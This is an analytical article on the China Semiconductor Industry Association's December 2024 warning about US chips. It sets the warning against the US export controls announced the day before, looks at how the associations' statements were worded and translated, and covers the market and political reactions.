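# The China Semiconductor Industry Association's December 2024 statement that US chips are "no longer safe and reliable"

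## The association and the US export controls of 2 December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on exports of chip technology to China. The next day the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA) said that US chips were "no longer safe and reliable" and that Chinese industries would have to be cautious in buying them. Associations for carmakers, communications companies and internet companies issued similar warnings at almost the same time, according to *China's Four Major Industry Associations Urge Caution in Purchasing U.S. Chips* (Liu, 2024), a report for the Chinese business outlet Caixin. All four statements were advice to companies, not government orders.

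### CSIA and its place in the world chip industry

CSIA represents China in the World Semiconductor Council (WSC), a forum of national and regional chip industry associations. *The World Semiconductor Council* (2016), published by the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), traces the council to a 1996 agreement between the United States and Japan and describes its purpose as promoting free and open trade in chips. The council's six member regions are China, Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei), the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States. As a member alongside SIA, CSIA could invoke the council's charter against Washington in December 2024.

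CSIA joined the council late. The two had been in talks since 2001, but relations were strained, and in 2003 both the council and SIA complained about China. *China now official member of chip council* (2006), a news item from June 2006, reported that CSIA took its seat as a full member at a ceremony in Beijing that week. *Group set to join world council* (Liu, 2006), a China Daily report, instead described that week's event as the signing of a memorandum inviting CSIA to apply. Liu's account is more specific and probably right about the date.

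The China Daily report also hints at CSIA's ties to the Chinese government. CSIA's chairman at the time, Yu Zhongyu, expected the government to ratify the accession agreement "very soon", and a purely private association would not normally need its government's ratification to join an industry forum.

The association's leadership comes partly from the companies that US controls target. In October 2025 DigiTimes, a technology news outlet, identified Chen Nanxiang as chairman of both CSIA and YMTC, a large Chinese maker of memory chips. A YMTC subsidiary was among the companies that the United States blacklisted on 2 December 2024.

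### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The December 2024 measures were the third big round of US chip export controls on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued the first on 7 October 2022. It required licences for the most powerful computing chips, computers containing them and some of the machinery needed to make them, and it restricted what US persons could do to help advanced chip production in China. In October 2023 BIS added more machinery, adjusted the performance limits for chips, and extended the chip licensing to more countries to stop buyers from routing chips around the rules. Both rounds restricted processors used to train and run large AI models, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. Neither was meant to end the ordinary chip trade, such as sales of simple control chips to Chinese carmakers. The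 Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted protecting US companies' revenue among the aims of both rounds, by letting them go on selling less advanced products to China (*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*).

### What changed on 2 December

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two objectives for the new controls in its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024): to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry. Earlier rounds had also restricted machinery, but here BIS openly named China's effort to supply itself as a target. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, called the rules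 "remarkably candid" on this point, but noted that US controls had so far sped up China's drive for self-reliance.

The package took legal effect at once, although companies had until 31 December to comply with most of it.

#### High-bandwidth memory

The most important newly controlled item was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another, with a very wide connection to the processor beside them. An AI processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle, waiting for data. Nearly every advanced AI chip therefore contains HBM, and CSIS cited an estimate that it makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the supply. Before December 2024 no US rule limited HBM sales to China as a whole, so Huawei could design its own AI chips and buy the memory from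 Samsung.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets the limit for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in terms of "memory bandwidth density", which is a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. The Bureau (BIS) used density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let designers switch to a larger number of smaller stacks. HBM above 2 GB/s per mm² needs a licence for export to China, and every stack in production at the time exceeded that limit. By default, BIS denies licence applications for Chinese companies.

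A second figure, 3.3, has caused some confusion. CSIS gave it as the point at which the country-wide control begins, and so, in effect, did The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, an article on a computing news site. It is actually the ceiling for an exception. The law firm Covington sets out the two numbers correctly, and Rhodium Group also puts the control threshold at 2. Below 3.3, a supplier from the United States or an allied country can ship HBM to China without a licence if it meets a set of conditions:

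- The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, with no distributor in between.
- The memory must go straight to the plant that packages it with the processor.
- The finished chip must, with narrow exceptions, stay below the US performance limits for AI chips.

Some packaging plants must also send the finished chips back to the supplier, which counts the stacks inside them. If more than 1 percent of the stacks are unaccounted for, the supplier must find out why, or report the gap to BIS within 60 days.

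Two generations of memory illustrate where the controls set the threshold. Shilov (2016), in *JEDEC Publishes HBM2 Specification as Samsung Begins Mass Production of Chips*, gave a bandwidth of 256 GB/s for a stack of second-generation memory, HBM2, and an area of 91.99 mm² for SK Hynix's package. For the next version, HBM2E, the hardware site ServeTheHome reported SK Hynix figures of 460 GB/s and a 110 mm² package (10 by 11 mm).

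HBM2: 256 ÷ 91.99 ≈ 2.8 GB/s per mm²

HBM2E: 460 ÷ 110 ≈ 4.2 GB/s per mm²

HBM2 and HBM2E both exceed 2, so both need a licence unless an exception applies. Only HBM2 is below 3.3 and can use the exception, though not all HBM2 qualifies. *JEDEC Updates HBM2 Memory Standard To 3.2 Gbps* (Smith, 2020) reports that a later revision of the standard raised the top speed to 307 GB/s per stack, which gives 3.34 on the same area, slightly above the limit. The Next Platform, which did not have exact package sizes, estimated 3.1 for HBM2 and 3.7 to 4.6 for HBM2E, which also puts HBM2 below 3.3 and HBM2E above it.

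The threshold is a problem for Huawei. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei's Ascend 910B processor used Samsung's HBM2E, which no Chinese memory maker could yet produce. Huawei and others had reportedly been stockpiling since early 2024, and the grace period to 31 December gave them a few more weeks to buy.

#### Machines, software and the reach of US law

BIS also put new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool. The equipment includes tools for etching, depositing and inspecting the layers of a chip, and some of the tools needed to make HBM. Part of the aim was to make multipatterning harder. In this technique, a factory exposes the same layer several times so that an older lithography machine can print finer features. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had used it to make AI chips for Huawei without the most advanced lithography machines. Some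 of the newly controlled software also helps older machines print finer features.

Controls on American machines achieve little if a Chinese factory can buy equivalents from Japan or South Korea. BIS addressed this on 2 December by adding two versions of the foreign direct product rule, under which US export controls can apply to goods made abroad with US technology. One covers advanced chipmaking tools going to China or other countries under the same restrictions. The other covers a much longer list of tools, but applies only to transactions involving at least one of 16 named Chinese organizations, including SMIC and several factories linked to Huawei.

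Under both versions, US law can apply to a foreign machine because of a chip inside it. Suppose a South Korean company builds a listed type of deposition tool that contains a small control chip. If the factory that made the chip used American equipment, the tool can fall under US jurisdiction, and selling it to China can require a US licence. BIS found American equipment so common in chip factories that it told exporters to treat any integrated circuit in a listed tool as a warning sign. CSIS called this "a remarkable expansion" and said it could in principle cover chipmaking tools from any company in the world. BIS exempted companies shipping from Japan, most EU countries and some others from certain of the licence requirements, but did not extend the exemption to South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

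A companion provision applies if such a tool contains any US-made chip, however small its share of the value. US chips had thus become a liability for toolmakers, since building one into a machine could bring the whole machine under US control. Replacing it with a Taiwanese or Korean chip would not have helped much, because the factory that made the replacement very likely used American equipment too. Buying fewer US chips, as CSIA was about to recommend, does not solve this problem.

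#### How many companies went on the Entity List

The last part of the package concerned the Entity List, BIS's list of organizations to which suppliers may not send US-controlled goods without a licence. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The committee adds organizations by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

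CSIA said that over 140 Chinese enterprises had been newly listed. Liu, in Caixin, reported 136 from China, two from South Korea, one from Japan and one from Singapore. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), matches Caixin's figures, with 140 additions, of which 136 have Chinese addresses. The other four (Kingsemi Japan, Skyverse in Singapore, ACM Research Korea and Empyrean Korea) appear from their names to be foreign arms of Chinese groups, so a count by ownership would come to 140. BIS also changed 14 existing entries, all of them Chinese, which brings the number of Chinese entries added or changed that day to 150. CSIA may have had this total in mind, but the 14 changed entries were not new listings.

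The 140 entries represent fewer than 140 separate businesses. Eleven carry the name Skyverse, a maker of inspection equipment, and several name the toolmaker Naura. The list includes nearly every prominent Chinese supplier of chipmaking equipment, according to Rhodium Group, along with materials firms, a leading developer of chip design software and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. BIS listed Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, and two investment firms, accusing them of helping Beijing acquire sensitive chip businesses abroad and move them to China. The list does not include CXMT, China's leading maker of standard memory chips and its best hope for homegrown HBM.

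A listed company needs a licence for everything subject to US export rules, including ordinary chips, and BIS reviews most of these applications with a presumption of refusal. For those companies, "unreliable" was a fair description of US supply. Rhodium Group doubted that the immediate damage would be large, since Chinese toolmakers had spent years stockpiling parts and reducing their dependence on American suppliers. The package cut off very little for the far larger number of Chinese companies that were not on the list and bought chips below the AI performance limits. Their worry was that they could lose access later, since BIS had now tightened the rules three times in little more than two years.

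### Two earlier warnings about US chips

Chinese bodies had called American chips unsafe before, though on different grounds. According to Caixin, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened a security review of the products Micron sold in China on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. The regulator had found serious security problems that posed a major risk to critical information infrastructure, meaning essential networks such as telecoms and energy. It told operators of such infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products, but did not forbid other Chinese companies to buy them.

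The second case was closer in form to CSIA's statement, because it also came from an association and had no regulator's decision behind it. On 16 October 2024, seven weeks before the December statements, the Cybersecurity Association of China published a report that accused Intel of frequent vulnerabilities and poor reliability and called for a security review of its products. That association complained about defects in one company's chips, while CSIA's warning covered all US chips and responded to a change in US law. Intel had a good deal at stake in whether Beijing acted on the call for a review, because China accounted for 27 percent of its revenue in 2023.

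## What the four statements of 3 December 2024 said

CSIA posted its text, titled "Statement!", at 5:55 pm on 3 December. *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, contains English translations of all four associations' statements. The Chinese chip-news site Laoyaoba carried three of the originals in full and most of the fourth, so readers can check the translations.

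### CSIA's three paragraphs

CSIA began by accusing Washington of undermining the industry's long-standing consensus on fairness and non-discrimination, the fair-trade purpose of the World Trade Organization, and the "spirit" of the WSC charter. It cited no article of any agreement, and undermining a charter's spirit is a weaker charge than breaching its terms.

CSIA's statement gave little detail about the US package. It mentioned the blacklisting of over 140 Chinese enterprises and the restrictions on chipmaking equipment and design software, but left out those on high-bandwidth memory. It also did not address Washington's national security argument, which the other three associations all attacked.

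The second paragraph contains the famous phrase. CSIA's reasoning goes like this:

1. The United States keeps tightening its controls on China, and does so arbitrarily.
2. This disrupts the supply chains of US companies and raises their operating costs.
3. The supply of US chips becomes less stable as a result.
4. US chips are therefore "no longer safe and reliable".
5. Chinese industries will have to be cautious about buying them.

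Relying on the second step is strange, because Chinese buyers had the more direct worry of losing access under a later US rule. CSIA came close to raising this worry when it complained of "arbitrary changes to trade rules", but it never said outright that buyers might be cut off. It also gave no figures and no example of a US chip that had failed to arrive.

In the fifth step, CSIA wrote that industries "will have to" (不得不) be cautious, as if US policy left them no choice, rather than directly recommending caution. It was also referring mainly to purchases by buyers outside the association. *Online mapping of Chinese and European ICT industrial associations* (Tan, Owens and Itagaki, 2015) described CSIA's roughly 520 members as companies and experts working in chip manufacturing, design and research. Some of those companies would gain if Chinese customers heeded the warning.

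The last paragraph is more conciliatory. CSIA described China's chip industry as rooted in globalization, promised to keep working with foreign companies, and urged the US government to return to the spirit of the WSC charter. It called on companies in "relevant countries and regions" to strive to become reliable suppliers, in effect inviting US companies' competitors. It also called on the Chinese government to support the stable development of reliable suppliers, without saying they had to be Chinese. It did not ask the government for import limits, tariffs or a security review.

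### What "safe" meant

Where CSIA and the other three associations gave a reason for distrusting US chips, they cited US policy and its effect on supply. None of them alleged that the chips had backdoors or were prone to failure, though an English reader may take "no longer safe" to mean that.

The October complaint against Intel, by contrast, named security flaws in its processors, Downfall and Reptar, and cited users' reports of crashes in two generations of Core i9 chips, according to Geopolitechs.

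The confusion comes partly from the Chinese word *anquan* (安全). Nyman, writing on Chinese security politics, explains that it is the Mandarin word for security but can also mean safe or stable. In its first paragraph, CSIA wrote of harm to the *anquan* and stability of the global chip supply chain, which CSET translated as "security". In the second, CSIA wrote that US chips were no longer *anquan*, which CSET translated as "safe". A reader of the Chinese sees the same word both times and can easily take the second use as a continuation of the first, meaning that US chips are no longer a secure supply.

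Chinese state media also varied in their English versions. Global Times' *Four Chinese industry associations call on companies to exercise caution* (2024) used "no longer safe and reliable", as CSET did. Xinhua's *Chinese associations urge caution in buying U.S. chips over semiconductor export control* (2024) used "no longer secure and reliable", which fits CSIA's argument better. China Daily's *US chips less reliable* (Cheng, 2024) said US chips had become "less secure and reliable", which is too mild, since CSIA wrote 不再安全、不再可靠, literally "no longer safe, no longer reliable".

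The next day, a Global Times editorial attributed the call for caution primarily to US neglect of the stability and security of supply chains, which confirmed the supply reading. *Why are American chips ‘no longer safe and reliable’?* (sunnylin01, 2024) reposted the editorial on a China Daily forum.

"Safe and reliable" was also an official label in China. WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series of Measures to Counter US Export Restrictions* (2024) reports that under government procurement standards from December 2023, Party and government bodies at township level and above must require processors, operating systems and databases that have passed "security and reliability" evaluations. Fortune (2024) reported that the approved list contained only Chinese suppliers, including Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon and the state-backed Phytium. To get the label, a foreign company would have had to submit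 its complete research documentation and code.

Officials who read CSIA's statement may well have noticed that it echoed the label, but CSIA probably was not referring to it. The list included no US processors, so they had no approval to lose, and "no longer" would have been an odd choice of words.

### The carmakers', communications and internet associations

CSIA represents chipmakers, while the other three associations mostly represent industries that buy chips. Liu said the car and internet sectors were among the largest users of American chips in China. Chinese cars used Nvidia and Qualcomm processors for driver assistance, along with simpler parts from companies such as Texas Instruments. Data centres relied heavily on Intel and AMD.

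The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers (CAAM) dates from 1987, according to Alphacast's *China Association of Automobile Manufacturers (CAAM)*. It has nearly 4,000 members, according to *China Association of Automobile Manufacturers*, a profile from OICA, the international carmakers' federation. Members include carmakers, parts suppliers, testing institutions and regional trade associations.

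The China Association of Communication Enterprises (CACE) brings together network operators, equipment makers and service providers. Tan and colleagues described it as a bridge between its members and the government. USITO's *MIIT to Handover Telecom Network Construction Certification to CACE* reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had transferred certification for building telecom networks to the association.

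The Internet Society of China (ISC) began in 2001 with more than 70 founding sponsors, including internet providers, equipment makers and research institutes. According to its profile for the United Nations' 2020 Internet Governance Forum, it had more than 1,200 members and a president, Shang Bing, who had come from the same ministry.

Reuters' *US chips are 'no longer safe,' Chinese industry bodies say* put the combined membership of the four associations at 6,400 companies. That figure probably overstates the number of separate chip buyers, because CAAM and ISC also have research institutes and other associations as members, and a large company can belong to more than one of the four.

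The three statements differ more than their headlines suggest:

| | Verdict on US chips | Advice to companies | Request to the Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAAM | Trust is being shaken; US automotive chips are "no longer reliable or safe" | Be cautious when buying US chips | None |
| CACE | Trust is shaken; US chips are "no longer reliable or safe" | Be cautious; work more with chip firms from other countries and regions; treat products made in China by domestic and foreign firms equally | Investigate the supply-chain security of critical information infrastructure, and take strong measures to keep it running safely |
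| ISC | Trust is shaken | Respond proactively; choose carefully when buying US chips; work more with chip firms from other countries and regions; actively use chips made in China by domestic and foreign firms | None |

CAAM's text is the narrowest. Its verdict covers only automotive chips, and its advice takes up a single sentence. It then welcomed foreign chip companies to invest in China and do joint research there, an offer that did not exclude American ones. (CSET has CAAM "encourage" them, but the Chinese word, 欢迎, is "welcome".)

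CACE went furthest, because only it asked Beijing for action that could lead to a restriction. The 2023 order against Micron's products had also concerned critical information infrastructure, and a new order would apply to companies like the network operators in CACE.

CACE asked for an investigation (调查), but Laoyaoba's introduction to the text used 审查 ("review") in quotation marks, which is the term for the formal procedure that Micron failed. CACE also wanted "strong measures" (有力措施) to protect the infrastructure. Wallstreetcn's *Four associations collectively voice! American chips are no longer reliable and safe* (2024) used that translation, and Xinhua used "robust". CSET has "favorable measures", which sounds more like a subsidy. The translator may have confused two Chinese words pronounced *youli*, one meaning strong and the other favourable.

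ISC's verdict on US chips was the mildest. It said that US policy had shaken the industry's trust in them, but did not call them unsafe or unreliable. In English, both CSET and Wallstreetcn have ISC calling for "proactive countermeasures", which sounds more aggressive than the Chinese. The Chinese term, 应对措施, means measures taken in response to something, and a company could follow that advice by finding a second supplier. Laoyaoba used a harsher term, 反制措施, for the Chinese government's own retaliation that day, a ban on exporting certain critical minerals to the United States.

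CACE and ISC were also the only two to advise companies on where else to buy. Both suggested buying from chip firms from countries and regions other than the United States, and buying chips made in China by Chinese or foreign companies.

The statements are less clear about chips that American companies make in China. WilmerHale notes that Intel and AMD both produce some kinds of processor there. Under ISC's wording, such a chip could be both a US chip, which companies should choose with care, and a chip made in China, which they should actively use. None of the four associations defined "US chip", but CAAM and CACE wrote of lost trust in chips from US companies, which suggests that they had the company's nationality in mind.

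On 5 December the Ministry of Finance published related draft rules on which products count as domestic in government procurement, where domestic products can get a price preference of up to 20 percent. According to WilmerHale, the draft's criteria were manufacture in China and the share of components and processing done there.

### Press summaries against the texts

None of the four associations told anyone to stop buying US chips, and none mentioned legacy chips, which are older and simpler types. But Asia Times reported that they had called on members "not to buy" American legacy semiconductors. The same article credited CSIA's argument about US companies' rising costs to CAAM. Digital Watch's *Chinese industry groups urge ditching US chips* misreported the associations' call for caution as a call to abandon US chips.

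The worst case is Firstpost's *US chips 'highly unsafe, easy to hack', say Chinese industry bodies* (2024). The words quoted in the headline appear in none of the four statements, and the article itself contains nothing about hacking.

Reuters was more careful, but its opening sentence said all four associations had told companies to "buy locally instead". CSIA and CAAM named no alternative for buyers, and CACE and ISC gave broader advice than buying locally, which Reuters explained for ISC later in the article. Reuters also noted that the associations gave no details of why US chips were unsafe. That is true if "unsafe" refers to the chips themselves, but the associations did give a reason for calling the supply insecure.

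Specialist readers made similar but smaller mistakes. WilmerHale says ISC told companies to prioritize chips made "locally or by joint ventures", but the Chinese text covers any foreign-funded company producing in China. CSET's introduction to its translation says all four associations encouraged companies to reconsider buying US chipmaking equipment as well as chips. The statements mention that equipment only as something the United States was refusing to sell.

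Only three of the four statements used the phrase "no longer safe and reliable" or something close to it, though several summaries, including Wallstreetcn's and the Global Times editorial, attributed it to all four.

### Signs of coordination

Reuters called the statements "a rare coordinated response", and their timing is consistent with that. Wallstreetcn's article with all four texts is marked 10:43, which must be Universal Time because 10:43 in Beijing was seven hours before CSIA published. The Beijing time was 6:43 pm, so the other three statements were probably public within 48 minutes of CSIA's.

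Mathew (2024), in *US chips are ‘no longer safe’ to buy*, described the texts as "similarly worded", and the Chinese originals have a good deal of language in common:

- CSIA, CAAM and CACE all wrote that US controls had affected "the stable supply of US chip products", in identical characters.
- CAAM, CACE and ISC all accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, and all wrote of shaken "trust and confidence".
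- CSIA, CACE and ISC all complained of "substantial harm".
- CACE and ISC gave nearly the same advice on alternative suppliers.

Some of this wording is common in Chinese official complaints about US controls and would prove little by itself, but one sentence is harder to explain that way. CSIA wrote that the arbitrariness of US controls on China had caused supply disruptions and higher costs for US companies, affecting the stable supply of US chips. CACE's version leaves out the disruptions and costs but is otherwise the same, saying that the arbitrariness of the controls had affected the stable supply of US chips. Either the two worked from shared material or one had the other's text.

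The statements differed in some respects, however. Only CSIA argued from the WSC charter, only CAAM brought up electric vehicles and the green transition, and only CACE accused the United States of "bullying". None of the four mentioned the others or said they were acting together. Most likely, the associations had agreed on the message or received it, and each then adapted it for its own industry.

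## How observers and US chipmakers read the statements

US chipmakers had a lot to lose if Chinese companies took the associations' advice. China was the world's largest chip market, with 29 percent of global sales in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's (2025) submission to the US Trade Representative. Some US companies depended on Chinese customers for an even larger share of their own sales.

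### What US chipmakers earned in China

Caixin published Liu's report with a machine-made English summary, which gives China's share of revenue for five companies and the change in their share prices on 3 December:

| | China's share of revenue | Share price on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | 46% (fiscal 2024) | −0.28% |
| Marvell | 43% (fiscal 2024) | −0.98% |
| Intel | 27% (2023) | −6.1% |
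| Texas Instruments | 19% (2023) | −2.25% |
| Nvidia | 17% (fiscal 2024) | +1.18% |

The 46 percent figure for Qualcomm is right if revenue is assigned to the country where the customer has its headquarters. The company's accounts, in *Segment Information*, use this method and report $17.8 billion from China out of $39.0 billion. Tri Duc (2024), in *Qualcomm earns $39 bln revenue, Vietnam 2nd biggest market*, gave 66 percent for the same year. That count apparently goes by where the chips were delivered, because it gives Vietnam 12 percent and the United States only 3, compared with 25 percent for the United States by headquarters. Foreign brands that assemble their devices in China probably account for much of the difference between the two China figures. The associations were advising Chinese companies, so 46 percent is the better measure of what Qualcomm stood to lose.

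Texas Instruments also counts sales by customer headquarters, and China's share was 19 percent in both 2023 and 2024. Intel's 27 percent and Nvidia's 17 percent are based on billing location, and Nvidia's figure was already out of date. In the quarter to 27 October 2024, China accounted for $5.4 billion of Nvidia's $35.1 billion in revenue, or 15 percent, and over the first nine months of its financial year the share was under 13 percent. Nvidia's Chinese sales grew by 38 percent in those nine months, but its sales elsewhere grew much faster.

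The trade looks far smaller in Chinese customs data. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memo from a Washington consultancy, used the data to rank the United States sixth among China's chip suppliers. Imports from the United States were $9.6 billion in the first ten months of 2024, about 3 percent of China's chip imports. But many American companies have their chips made in Taiwan or South Korea, and those chips don't normally enter China as US goods. Qualcomm alone earned almost twice the customs figure from Chinese customers in a year, although part of its revenue is patent fees. The customs data are more useful for showing the trend. Imports from the United States were up about 46 percent on 2023, so Chinese companies were buying more American goods just before the associations urged caution.

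Chinese buyers also stood to lose, particularly in AI. Rhodium Group described Nvidia as the largest supplier of AI chips to China in 2024, with sales of around a million units by most estimates, while Huawei was rumoured to be struggling to fill orders from customers such as Baidu. It concluded that Beijing could not itself restrict Nvidia's sales if it wanted to keep pace with the United States.

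### One day of share prices

CSIA posted its statement at 4:55 am New York time, so US investors had a full trading day to react. In its summary, Caixin interprets the falls in chip shares as a sign of unease, but the falls didn't correspond to the companies' exposure to China. Qualcomm was the most exposed of the five, yet its share price barely changed, and Nvidia's rose.

The biggest falls also have other explanations. Intel had announced the departure of its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, the day before. Microchip Technology, which makes control chips for cars and other machines, fell 7 percent, but on 2 December it had announced a factory closure and warned of weak sales. Marvell issued its forecast for the next quarter on 3 December, which gave investors a separate reason to trade its shares (Marvell, 2025). Investors were also still reacting to the new US controls and China's ban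 on mineral exports.

The summary isn't a very reliable record either. It lists identical falls for Marvell and Broadcom, which may be an error, and dates Texas Instruments' fall to 2023.

### An official wish or soft advice

CSET argued that the Chinese Communist Party controls all industry associations in China, so the statements reflect the leadership's concerns. An industry analyst whom Liu cited said the government wanted companies to avoid American chips unless they had no choice.

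CSET's argument would apply to any coordinated statement by Chinese associations. It gives a reason to think the leadership approved of this one, but not that companies would comply. The analyst's reading has better support, because officials were pressing companies, including telecom companies and carmakers, to replace US chips before the statements came out. The Semiconductor Industry Association listed several examples from media reports. A directive called Document 79 encouraged state-owned companies to replace US information technology by 2027. In April 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told state telecom companies to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. An alliance that two ministries had set up also kept an unpublished list of approved Chinese car chips, reportedly covering 1,800 products from 200 suppliers.

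The Asia Group saw closer coordination between the government and state-backed associations, and it compared the statements with the October complaint against Intel. It called the associations' warning to companies an attempt to encourage a nationalist boycott, but its memo misquotes them as urging companies to be "extremely cautious", which is stronger than anything in the four texts. The memo also attributes the request for an investigation of critical infrastructure to the association that had complained about Intel, when the request actually came from CACE.

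If the government did want companies to buy fewer US chips, it had a reason to let associations ask for it. Wang Feiyun, a Beijing-based columnist quoted by Asia Times, called this a smart move because Washington would have no grounds for a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO). That is mostly right, since WTO rules bind governments, but a government can still break trade rules through informal guidance. In 1988 a panel under the earlier GATT trade agreement ruled against Japan over guidance its government had given to Japanese chipmakers. To bring a similar case, Washington would have had to show that Beijing was behind the associations' advice, and the similar wording of their statements would not have been enough evidence.

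Tom Nunlist of Trivium China, a policy research consultancy, told Reuters that companies could see the warnings as soft advice. He said they might listen, but whether they acted would depend on the market.

Nunlist and CSET can both be right, because CSET explained where the statements came from and Nunlist predicted their effect. His prediction was the safer one in December 2024, because the associations had set no deadline or target and threatened no penalty, and data centres that needed Nvidia's chips still needed them after the statements.

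### The mineral ban of the same day

Nunlist thought that China's new export ban on critical minerals mattered much more, and took it as a sign that "the gloves are off". The ban is in Announcement 46, China's Ministry of Commerce's *关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告* (2024), whose title refers to stronger controls on exports of dual-use items to the United States. Dual-use items are goods with both civilian and military uses. The announcement has three main provisions:

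- Nobody may export dual-use items from China to US military users or for military use in the United States.
- The ministry will "in principle" refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and will check the users and uses of graphite more strictly.
- Anyone, in any country, who passes such items of Chinese origin to a US organization or person in breach of these rules is legally liable.

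The second provision also covers civilian buyers, which The Asia Group missed when it described the ban as applying to American users that support the military. Asia Times's phrase "completely banned" is slightly too strong, because "in principle" leaves the ministry some room for exceptions. In practice, the rule resembles the presumption of denial that BIS applies to companies on its Entity List.

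The third provision extends the ban beyond China's borders. A South Korean trader who buys Chinese germanium and resells it to an American lens maker would be breaking Chinese law. Rhodium Group doubted that Beijing could enforce such rules, because Chinese officials have much less influence abroad than BIS. If they tried to inspect a company in a country friendly to Washington, that country's government could refuse them visas.

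The ban had legal force that the associations' advice lacked. The ministry acted under China's Export Control Law, its announcement took effect on publication, and it could refuse a licence or pursue an offender. The associations had no such powers over buyers of American chips, so a Chinese carmaker could order from Texas Instruments on 4 December without breaking any of their rules.

The practical difference between the ban and the statement was smaller. Gallium and germanium go into high-performance chips, and antimony has several defence uses. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, China produced about 98 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and an estimated 60 percent of its germanium. But earlier Chinese controls had already cut most of the trade with the United States. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* reports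 that China had sent the United States no unprocessed or wrought gallium or germanium over the preceding year, and that its antimony shipments had fallen 97 percent after controls that autumn. CSIS therefore called the ban "largely symbolic", though it noted that China had never before aimed mineral controls at the United States alone. Nunlist was right that the ban was the more serious step, but mainly because it was law and because it showed what Beijing might do with minerals it was still shipping.

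### Bargaining with Trump

Rhodium Group thought Beijing was retaliating partly to prepare for a negotiation with Donald Trump, who was due to return to the presidency in January 2025 and had promised heavy tariffs on Chinese goods. It also thought Beijing wanted to dissuade US partners such as Japan and the Netherlands from matching the American controls, by showing them that they could face similar restrictions.

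Rhodium Group based this reading mainly on the mineral ban and other government measures, not on the associations' statements. The mineral ban is useful for bargaining because the ministry can suspend it in return for something. The four associations' advice is harder to use in a deal, since Beijing had never formally issued it and companies could keep following it afterward. The advice also put little pressure on Japanese or Dutch companies, which stood to gain because CSIA, CACE and ISC were encouraging the use of suppliers from other countries.

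The Asia Group did include the statements in its analysis, and it read the timing of China's measures as a signal to Trump that China would answer new tariffs and technology controls. It added that Beijing might hold back some of its response to leave room to negotiate with him. This second point fits the statements better, because they let China show displeasure without using up a formal measure.

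### Confidence in other suppliers

Chinese commentators put more weight on China's own strength. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times quoted in Juan Zhang's *Biden Administration's Final Clash with China on the Chip Front* (China Focus), wrote that the statements reflected the growing reliability of domestic chip supply and of partnerships outside the United States. He admitted that China still had technical gaps, but expected its huge market to help new technology mature. Zhang stressed the associations' openness to foreign partners and saw a wish to work more with developing countries. The statements do support her point about openness, but none of them mentions developing countries.

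The Global Times editorial of 4 December put the actual effect of the new US rules at "close to zero", citing Huawei's recovery from earlier sanctions. This conflicts with the associations' case, because rules that hardly matter can't have made US chips too unreliable to buy. It also conflicts with the editorial's own warning that the rules would severely disrupt global supply chains.

Trade figures only weakly supported the confident reading. A columnist writing as "Jindou", whom Asia Times also quoted, pointed out that China's chip exports were growing faster than its imports and expected that China would one day not need to import chips. In the first ten months of 2024, exports rose 19.6 percent to 246 billion units and imports rose 15 percent to 456 billion. But because imports started from a much higher level, those percentages imply that the gap grew from about 191 billion units to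 210 billion. A cheap control chip and an AI processor also each count as one unit, and China lagged most in processors.

### The US industry's reply

SIA, the US chipmakers' association, described the calls to limit purchases as "unhelpful" and told Reuters that any claim that American chips were no longer safe or reliable was "simply inaccurate". It also asked both governments to avoid further escalation and repeated its view that export controls should be narrow and aimed at specific security objectives.

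The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) hardened its tone over the next two months. On 23 December the Biden administration opened a Section 301 investigation into China's chip policies, a procedure that can lead to tariffs. The *SIA Statement on Biden Administration's Launch of Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2024) described the calls and the claims about safety as "particularly troubling". In February, SIA's submission to the investigation listed the statements under "Industry Messaging", alongside the mineral ban and China's security reviews of foreign companies. SIA wrote that the Chinese associations had called US chips "unsafe" and "unreliable", but did not include the reason they gave.

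That would be a good answer to a complaint about defects, but CSIA's complaint was about unstable supply.

Qualcomm, one of the largest US chipmakers, had described the same problem to investors in its November 2024 annual report. It warned that Chinese customers might switch to their own chips or to competitors' because they feared losing access to Qualcomm's. It also gave an example that CSIA did not use. On 7 May 2024, the US Commerce Department revoked Qualcomm's licence to sell 4G and certain other chips to Huawei, effective immediately. Qualcomm had earned about $560 million from Huawei's purchases in that financial year and expected no further revenue from them.

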